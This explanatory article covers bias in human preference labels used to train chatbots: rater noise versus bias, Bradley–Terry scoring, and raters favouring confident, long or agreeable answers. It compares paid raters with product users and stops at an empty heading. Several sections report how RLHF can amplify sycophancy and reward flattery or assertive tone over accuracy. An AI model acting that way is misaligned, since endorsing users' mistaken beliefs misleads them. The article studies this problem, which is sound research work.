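# Rater bias in human preference data, and collecting preferences from users instead of paid raters

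## Preference labels and the difference between noise and bias

A preference label records which of two model outputs for the same prompt a person preferred, or that the person called them tied. Companies that build chatbots and image generators collect hundreds of thousands of these labels to rank models and to train them to produce more of what people picked. Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, that the method works because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one.

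A rater is anyone whose choice becomes a preference label, whether or not they are paid. Only some of the reasons for a rater's choice relate to the quality of the output. A rater may be tired, press the wrong button, prefer short answers, or favor whichever answer looks like it took more work. Some developers have responded by collecting choices from people who already use the system for their own purposes, instead of hiring people to label.

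### What one label holds

In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter the shorter blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other says the color comes from the way light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the first, and the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the pick. Image preference labels have the same structure. Each entry in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of over half a million choices, contains a prompt, two generated pictures, and either the picture the user preferred or a tie.

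Preference datasets leave out much of the information about how each choice was made. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report that outside researchers typically get the prompts, answers and choices, often with a timestamp and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. Researchers rarely learn how long the rater had been working or what the rater had just read. Datasets also tend to omit how strongly the rater preferred one answer. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, researchers had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each mark to a plain choice for training. Lambert notes that the choice is also only relative. A rater who sees two wrong answers can still pick one, which shows only that it was the less bad of the two.

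A preference label also doesn't always reflect a firm opinion. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 paid raters on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, to choose between two chatbot answers and then justify their choice. On one trial in five, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Raters missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap easier to miss. Even so, the raters and the task were ordinary, and most raters could not reliably recognise their own choices a moment later.

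### From choices to a trained model

To get from a pile of choices to a score for each output, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If outputs A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five to every score changes no prediction. Suppose raters pick A over B 70% of the time. The gap between A and B is then ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. If they pick B over C 60% of the time, the gap between B and C is about 0.41. A therefore scores roughly 1.25 above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 78% of the time, even though no rater has compared them. This prediction assumes one score per output is enough to predict every comparison. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

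The items can also be whole models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to rank chatbots from votes by visitors to a public website.

A reward model supplies the scores that training needs for outputs nobody has compared. It is a neural network, usually a language model with one extra layer, that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to train one. For each labelled pair, the network scores both answers and receives a penalty of −ln P(chosen beats rejected). The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if the rejected answer leads by two points. Over many thousands of pairs, training pushes the scores towards values that reproduce the raters' choices.

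Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to score the language model's answers and trains the language model to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, taking larger steps where the model has the order wrong. This is much simpler to run, but it learns from the same pairs under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. If something other than quality biased the choices, either method can pass that bias on to the finished model.

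### Noise, taste and bias

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer gives a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two raters could disagree about which answer is better.

Two raters may prefer different answers to the same prompt for at least three reasons, and the stored labels look identical in each case. One rater may have clicked the wrong side, which is label noise, a random error that favours no particular kind of output. The raters may have different tastes, with one wanting a checklist and the other a quick reply. Or one rater may have skimmed both answers and chosen the longer one because length looks like effort. If raters do this consistently, it is rater bias, meaning that their labels are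 skewed by something other than the quality the developer wants them to measure.

Whether a rater's taste counts as bias therefore depends on the purpose of the label. A liking for detail is bias if the label should measure accuracy, but not if the developer wants to know which answer that person prefers.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if clearer instructions or correcting a mistake would resolve it. Disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences is taste, which is information that researchers should record.

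Differences in taste explain much of the disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by hand. Different preferences about length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, in 14% and 24%. These shares overlap because a disagreement can have several causes. They are also rough, since three of the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same pairs separately. The effect on training is clearer, as standard reward models gave contested pairs score gaps much like those for pairs on which everyone agreed. The models therefore scored one answer as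 clearly better even when raters were split by taste.

Automatic estimates of label noise vary widely between datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags suspect labels, over several public datasets. It flagged 3.58% of HelpSteer, 38.97% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. These figures are hard to treat as error rates, because programs of this type look for labels that clash with the pattern in the rest of the data. They will tend to flag honest minority tastes and miss a bias that most raters share, since that bias is part of the pattern.

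### Why bias does more damage than noise

Suppose careful, unbiased raters would prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, but 10% of the votes come from people who click at random. The random votes split evenly, so the recorded win rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. The preferred answer still leads, and it would lead with 60% even if half of all votes were random.

Suppose the 10% of raters who clicked at random instead always picked the longer answer. A longer answer with a true win rate of 45% would then have a measured win rate of 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 100% = 50.5%, so the worse answer would appear to be better.

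| True win rate of the longer answer | Recorded, with 10% random votes | Recorded, with 10% always choosing the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 46% |
| 45% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 70% | 68% | 73% |

Random votes pull every win rate towards 50% but never past it, so they cannot change which answer wins. The raters who favor longer answers shift every result towards the longer one, which then wins whenever its true win rate is above about 44.4%.

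Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't correct either distortion. With random clickers, the result settles at 68% instead of 70% however many people vote, though the extra votes reduce sampling error and so make the correct order more certain. With raters who favor longer answers, extra votes make the wrong order more certain. After 100 votes, the two answers are about equally likely to lead, but after 100,000 the worse answer leads almost every time.

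Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a general formula in which the recorded win rate equals the true rate plus f × δ, where f is the share of labels under some influence and δ is how far that influence moves the choice. For the raters who favor length, f is 0.10 and δ is 0.55, which gives the 5.5 points above. More data removes only the deviations that average out to zero.

Their own concern is that stressful working conditions shift what paid raters reward. They have not measured this hypothesised effect, but they use illustrative numbers to show how a small shift could grow. If 20% of labels shift by 15 percentage points towards one answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the Bradley–Terry gap rises from zero to 0.12. In an idealised version of RLHF, training then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting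 model. With λ at 0.1, a value chosen only to show the scale, the odds more than triple.

Experiments on actual reward models mostly show that they tolerate random noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that randomly swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of pairs had no significant effect on reward-model performance. This is a severe test, because swapping a label does twice the harm of replacing it with a random one. Wu found a similar accuracy curve in two reward models, but also measured the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. But the score gap fell by half once about 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller model, and about 33% in the larger.

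Which labels were wrong also mattered a great deal. Most of the signal survived when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners, but swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. Noise also introduced some bias. Swapping half the labels left nothing to learn, yet it raised the correlation between the smaller model's scores and answer length from 0.16 to 0.39.

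A reward model can also exaggerate a bias in its data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured the correlation between certain bias features and preferences. It was +0.36 for the trained models and −0.12 for people, so the models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. The researchers traced this to imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data.

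A rater's bias changes a ranking only when it affects the two outputs differently, as a preference for longer answers does. A rater who scores every answer one point too low on a five-point scale leaves the difference between two answers intact, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences. Graded scores do add a problem of their own, since they can be wrong by varying degrees, while a two-way choice can only be flipped (*Beyond Binary Preferences*, 2026).

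### Paid raters, volunteers and product users

Paid raters are hired to label outputs, usually for prompts someone else wrote. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. Unpaid volunteers compare outputs on public sites such as Chatbot Arena, where a visitor enters any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes before the site reveals which model wrote which answer. Product users use a system for their own purposes, and the developer records the choices they make while using it.

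These groups differ in size as well as motive. Chiang and colleagues report that 143 people contributed the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's dataset, an average of nearly 2,400 each. Their own site had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, an average of fewer than three each. One person's habits can therefore strongly affect Anthropic's dataset but barely affect the site's, although a habit that most contributors share would remain in both.

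Crowd-free collection gathers preference labels from a product's users instead of hired crowd workers. Pick-a-Pic is the standard example for images. To collect it, Kirstain and colleagues built a free image generator, advertised it on social media, and recorded which picture each person kept. They describe the contributors as "real, intrinsically-motivated users, rather than paid crowd workers", and argue that whoever wrote the prompt knows what the picture was for.

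The evidence comes from asking friends and colleagues to guess the users' choices. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 70.5% for a model trained on users' choices. Part of what the guessers missed is surely the user's intention, but a passing whim or careless click would also lower their score. The result therefore does not establish that users' labels are less biased than paid raters' labels.

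The word "crowd" causes some confusion in this literature. Chiang and colleagues call Chatbot Arena's votes "crowdsourced" because a great many unpaid visitors cast them, while "crowd-free" means without hired raters. Chatbot Arena's voters fall somewhere between hired raters and ordinary users, because they are unpaid and bring their own questions but have come to a site that exists to compare models.

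## What sways raters besides the quality of the answer

A rater can tell within seconds whether an answer sounds confident, is long or takes the user's side. Checking whether it is correct takes much longer, so raters have a reason to judge by those traits instead. Researchers have measured several resulting biases, mostly in paid raters, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

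### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early demonstration of rater bias in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using paid raters from Prolific. They first examined what a single quality score captures. One group of raters marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models.

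The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each kind of error took off a text's score. Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and errors that misrepresented the request lowered it far less, so a text with factual errors could still score well.

Raters also struggled to judge one thing at a time. The researchers planted some texts that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters scored these below the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked the planted texts as less factually accurate and more self-contradictory, which a mismatch with the prompt can't cause. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and let it influence their answers to the specific questions. The specific questions also influenced overall scores, which tracked errors more closely when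 raters had just checked the text for them.

The second experiment varied the tone of the answers. The researchers added an instruction to each prompt, telling the model to answer authoritatively, as if it knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if it didn't. Two other instructions asked for simple words, as if for a child, or technical language, as if from an expert. Raters saw the 1,500 resulting texts but not the instructions. One group scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers carefully checked 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

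| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by paid raters | Factual errors found by researchers | Misrepresented requests found by paid raters | Misrepresented requests found by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

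Paid raters reported the most factual errors in the cautious texts and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers found nearly twice the error rate in the assertive texts as in the cautious ones. Raters reported errors at about one eleventh of the researchers' rate for assertive texts, but at more than half of it for cautious texts. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the flat fee of 60p per pair gave them little reason to search for long.

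It is uncertain how much more often the assertive texts were wrong. If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly, they examined about 60 texts per instruction, so the gap between 12.5% and 24.6% amounts to only seven or eight texts. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. It is much more certain that raters missed most of the errors in the assertive texts, because the shortfall there is 22 percentage points.

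Complex language had less effect on how raters judged facts. They flagged similar shares of the simple and complex texts for factual errors, although the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex ones. Complex language did make repetition harder to notice. Raters flagged it in 3.2% of complex texts, while the researchers found it in 15.2%.

Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't show which way the influence runs, since a good answer may also sound more confident. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects scores, because assertive texts scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious texts scored lowest. But the cautious instruction sometimes made the answers worse, and raters were right to mark those answers down. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model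 explained ordinary gin instead and suggested asking a friend.

Hosking and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that training passes the bias on to models. Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, but the two models also differ in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* later found that reward models can give higher scores to features that people slightly dislike, so a trained model's confident tone may not come from its raters alone.

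These experiments involved only paid raters, who had to imagine that they had sent the prompt, so the results don't show whether real users would do better or worse. Users might do worse because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to, but they might do better because they can find out whether an answer was good by using it, as when someone follows a bad recipe.

### Length, formatting and position

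Hosking and colleagues also plotted quality scores against length and found that paid raters preferred longer texts, up to the length where the texts began to repeat themselves. This need not be a bias, since a longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in roughly four in ten disagreements, which likewise shows that raters care about length but not that they are wrong to. Researchers could isolate the effect of length by padding an answer without adding information and measuring how many more votes it wins.

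*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models that listen to a person and reply aloud. Human evaluators heard a recorded user and two replies from unnamed models, chose the better reply on a stated ability, such as recognising the speaker's emotion, and briefly explained their choice. The models often regained coherence by talking for longer, so evaluators who chose the longer reply may simply have been choosing the better one. The paper also reports position and length biases in AI judges, but those findings can't replace evidence about human raters.

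The effect of formatting is hard to separate from that of length, because answers with headings and lists tend to be longer. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, even though 52% of the ChatGPT answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. Hosking's own raters noticed layout problems more readily than factual errors. They reported formatting errors in 3.2% of the texts written without a hidden instruction, where the researchers found none.

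Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer on a particular side or the one shown first. Placing answers at random cancels it out, because position then has no connection to content. Suppose some raters always choose the answer on the left. With random placement, each model appears there equally often, so these raters' votes have the same effect as random clicks. If the same model always appears on the left, it gets all their votes and can beat a better model. Random placement can't cancel a preference for long or confident answers, because length and confidence are part of the answer itself.

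### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked at whether raters favor answers that agree with the user. They used the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which paid raters play the user. They recorded features of each answer, such as whether it matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features stay the same.

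The regression used a list of features that people can name, and it correctly predicted 71.3% of raters' choices that were not in its training data. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features.

This result can't separate flattery from good judgement, though. A user who says that Paris is the capital of France should get an answer that agrees. To count agreement as a bias, researchers need to know whether the user was right.

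Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta made that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI grader to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the user's claim. It also judged whether the claim was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test items. People made all the choices between answers, and the AI only described what they had chosen.

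The researchers applied this method to three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices made by paid raters, and Chatbot Arena contains votes from its visitors. Community Alignment, which was built to study differences in values, contains data from annotators in five countries who chose among four answers at a time.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
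|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Most of the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes from ties. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in both datasets, but only 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The effect is modest, and about as strong among HH-RLHF's paid raters as among Chatbot Arena's unpaid visitors, who asked their own questions.

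The datasets differ more on some kinds of claim than they do on average. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which is mostly what a developer would want. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 3.4 points among HH-RLHF's paid raters but 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's visitors. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the answer that disagreed with the user.

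The stakes of the claim also had opposite effects in the two datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. One plausible explanation is that people want support most when the quarrel is their own, while someone paid to play the part finds it easier to be stern. This can't be confirmed from the data, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and rater instructions, and Chatbot Arena's visitors chose to come and vote. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat the measured preference as partly a product of who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

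Even a modest agreement effect can matter once training begins. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when biased labels make a model more sycophantic. Some of the answers a model already gives to a prompt endorse the user's belief, and others don't. To a first approximation, training raises the share of endorsing answers if their average reward is higher than that of the rest, and lowers it if their average is lower.

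For a small amount of training, if p is the share of endorsing answers, gap is the difference in average reward and λ is again the strength of the drift penalty, then

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × gap / λ

Suppose a model endorses a mistaken belief in 20% of its answers, and those answers earn 0.12 more reward than the others, the gap that a 53 to 47 split in votes produces. The approximation is too crude when λ is 0.1, but the exact calculation is easy if all answers within each group earn the same reward. As in the previous section's example, the odds of endorsing it more than triple, here from 0.25 to 0.83, so the model endorses the mistake in about 45% of its answers.

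The sign of the total gap determines whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic. If raters penalize the false content more than they reward the agreement, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. The figures for invalid claims therefore matter more than the overall averages. The invalid-claim figures are positive in Chatbot Arena for moral and personal claims, barely positive in HH-RLHF, and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

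### Labels without a settled preference

The biases above distort a preference the rater already has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels record no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random replies.

The researchers describe several reasons a rater's label on an AI output may not reflect a real preference. The rater may have no view and answer only because the form requires it, which they call a non-attitude. The rater may also form a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and form a different one the next day. Or the rater may have misread the task. Only a label that reflects a real taste or value should count fully as training data.

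Nobody can observe these states directly, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater's judgements are consistent. A developer can show the rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare the rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. Someone with a stable preference should give similar responses each time.

The researchers ran the repetition and rewording checks on existing data. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to help with various requests. The researchers paired near-identical items scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they used a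 much larger pool of PRISM pairs and got about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as similar.

The clearest evidence that something besides quality sways raters comes from 44 cases in PRISM where a person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (the rater had no real opinion), 14 as preferences formed on the spot, 4 as mistakes with the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

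The researchers sorted the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so their finding that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes largely follows from the sorting method. The 57% they classed as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases they selected, not of labels in general.

The rewording check used seven pairs of requests from PluriHarms. Three pairs asked for essentially the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired scores on these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a close paraphrase. In each of the other four pairs, one request was judged clearly worse, but in 7.9% of the paired scores, raters scored the milder request as worse by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which requests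 were equivalent and which were worse.

To estimate what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters, Ghafouri and colleagues first measured how consistent each person was. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in a random group. Most people's ratios were well below 1, so the typical rater was more consistent than chance.

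People in the more consistent half rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests.

It's unclear what the 18.6% figure counts. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. The figure could mean 17 flips out of about 91 requests, or both counts together out of about 150. The paper doesn't reconcile these numbers. If the second reading is right, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the verdicts.

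The measure also counts sensible distinctions as inconsistency, because requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives 10 to a mild request about self-harm and 90 to a dangerous one gets a high inconsistency score, while someone who gives 90 to everything on the theme gets a low one. So the filter may partly select strict raters, which would by itself explain why the remaining raters find more harm. The result shows that the choice of raters can change a safety label, but not that the new label is better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

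A rater can have a preference and still choose inconsistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a weak preference for answer A over answer B might pick A 75% of the time. If asked twice, that rater would give conflicting choices 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable. They object when the choice reflects no preference, or when it depends on something a model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of a question.

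Scores can also change while the preference stays the same. A rater might score two answers 90 and 70 in a generous mood, and 60 and 40 in a strict one. Each score drops by 30 points, but a preference label would record the same winner. Standards that rise as models improve would have a similar effect. The PRISM and PluriHarms results come from scores of single items, so they probably overstate how often people would reverse a direct choice between two answers.

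Consistency also doesn't show that a rater is judging answers correctly. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repetition check, even if the developer meant something else, and so will one who always prefers confident answers.

Even so, a weak preference or change of mood doesn't comfortably account for scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. Most raters in Wu's experiment failed to notice that answers had been swapped, which also suggests that many choices make little lasting impression on raters. Repeating direct comparisons would give a better estimate of how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget.

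### Stress while labelling

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters' working conditions can bias their labels. They think raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, and that put off practical advice. Their formula in the previous section describes how a small shift like this in the labels can grow during training.

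Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways distressing material could affect preference ratings. Workers who also moderate violent or abusive content may still be under strain from it when they label preferences. The preference work may also be distressing, since some prompts concern suicide, abuse or violence. In either case, the ratings of people who work for the same contractor on the same schedule could shift together. A developer who checks quality by comparing raters would then see good agreement and miss the problem.

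Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of n, and ρ measures how closely judgements within a group resemble each other, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 20.9 and the effective number is about 48. The 0.1 is a guess, because nobody has measured ρ among preference raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure precisely, but no larger.

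The proposal that strain affects raters' preference labels rests almost entirely on argument and includes no direct evidence that strain changed anyone's labels. Researchers and journalists have reported psychological strain, high daily volumes and poor support among content moderators, who do related work. Psychologists have also found that people use their current feelings as a guide when they evaluate things.

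Their planned pilot wouldn't fill this gap. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of training, and test whether software can reliably detect the predicted emotional style in the answers. A positive result would validate the software but wouldn't show what caused the style, which could have come from many sources, including a company's deliberate choice to make its model warm.

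If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material, even after controlling for changes in the prompts. Only companies with the raters' work histories can test this on existing data, though an outside team could run a controlled experiment. Product users don't share a workplace, but their labels could have the same problem, because someone who asks a chatbot about grief or loneliness may be in distress when they vote.

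## Choosing between paid raters and a product's own users

Paid raters and product users differ in many ways besides pay.

| | Paid raters | Product users |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Payment, often a flat fee per item | Getting a useful answer or picture |
| Knowledge of what the prompt's author wanted | Usually a guess | First-hand, though sometimes vague |
| Instructions | Detailed guidelines that the developer can revise | Usually a button with no criteria |
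| Effort | As much as the developer pays for and checks | As much as the user feels like giving, which is usually none |
| Fact-checking | The developer can require it, but a flat fee discourages it | Optional, though users may learn later that an answer was wrong |
| Expertise | The developer can hire specialists | Uneven, since people often ask about things they don't know |
| Demographic spread | The developer can set quotas | Whoever uses the product and chooses to respond |
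| Cost | Around $500,000 for a small contract | Little per label, but the product must first attract users |

### What the prompt's author knows

The main argument for collecting preferences from users is that they know what they wanted. Someone who asks an image generator for a castle at dusk may want it for a children's book or a horror poster, and a paid rater choosing between two images has to guess which.

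In the guessing experiment by Kirstain and colleagues, introduced in the first section, outsiders scored 68.0%. The test set had 500 prompts, each from a different user. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's preferred picture or correctly predicted a tie. It earned half a point if either the prediction or the user's label was a tie, but not both. The half points probably explain why random guessing scored as much as 56.8%, since always predicting a tie earns at least half a point every time.

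PickScore, the researchers' model, scored 70.5%. Kirstain and colleagues argue that this result shows the importance of using real users. But PickScore, like the outsiders, had no access to what the user had in mind, since its only inputs are the prompt and the pictures. Its 2.5-point lead over the outsiders must come from something else, such as having learned what people on this site tend to like. The researchers also tuned how readily PickScore predicted a tie, but did no such tuning for the outsiders. With 500 test items, each score has a standard error of up to about two points, so the lead may partly be luck.

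Kirstain and colleagues didn't ask users to judge the same pictures twice, so nobody knows how often users would have made the same choice again. If users repeated their choices only three quarters of the time, outsiders who correctly predicted 68% of those choices would be close to the limit.

The user's choice also defined the correct answer, so an outsider with better judgement than the user would have lost points for disagreeing. The experiment supports asking the person who wrote the prompt when the aim is to please that person, but it doesn't show who is better at judging quality. A more direct test would be to tell half of the outsiders what each picture was for and measure how much their predictions improved.

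People who write a prompt know what they wanted, but they often also want to be right. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, an open question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Someone else would have less reason to reward flattery. The previous section's results on invalid moral and personal claims give this some support, since Chatbot Arena's visitors favored agreement much more than HH-RLHF's paid raters did. But those paid raters were also judging answers to their own messages, so having a real stake in the question may matter more than having written it.

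Having one person hold the conversation and another judge the answers is also awkward. Lambert points out that a conversation needs to continue in real time, which is hard if the first person can't reply until the second has judged each answer.

### Effort and fact-checking

Chiang and colleagues checked whether visitors to Chatbot Arena vote as careful judges would. They took 160 random votes comparing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B and 160 comparing it with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers told the students to check facts carefully with tools such as a search engine. Each item took three to five minutes, or about 8 to 13 hours for 160 items.

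| | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with Expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agreed with Expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

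Chiang and colleagues say that visitors agreed with experts 5 to 10 points less often than experts agreed with each other. They attribute this mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Averaged across the two experts, though, the gap is about 14 points for the Llama comparison and only 1 point for the GPT-3.5 comparison, where visitors agreed with Expert 2 more often than Expert 1 did. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no right answer. Unlike the visitors, they also didn't know what each prompt was for, so the visitors may have been right in some of their disagreements with the experts.

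The win rates suggest that visitors' mistakes reduced GPT-4-Turbo's measured lead. In both match-ups, it won less often among visitors than with either expert. Its Bradley–Terry lead over Llama-2-13B is about 1.5 on the visitors' votes and 1.9 to 2.1 on the experts'. Random clicking could explain the smaller lead, but so could overlooked factual errors if the weaker model makes more of them. Overlooking those errors could also put the less accurate of two closely matched models ahead.

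The students had firm instructions and plenty of time, so this is not a comparison between users and ordinary paid raters. Hosking's flat-fee raters had similar instructions and still missed most of the errors in assertive texts. Careful checking seems to depend more on time and incentives than on whether the rater is a user. A developer can pay a rater to spend five minutes on an answer, but has no comparable way to get a user to do so.

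### Expertise

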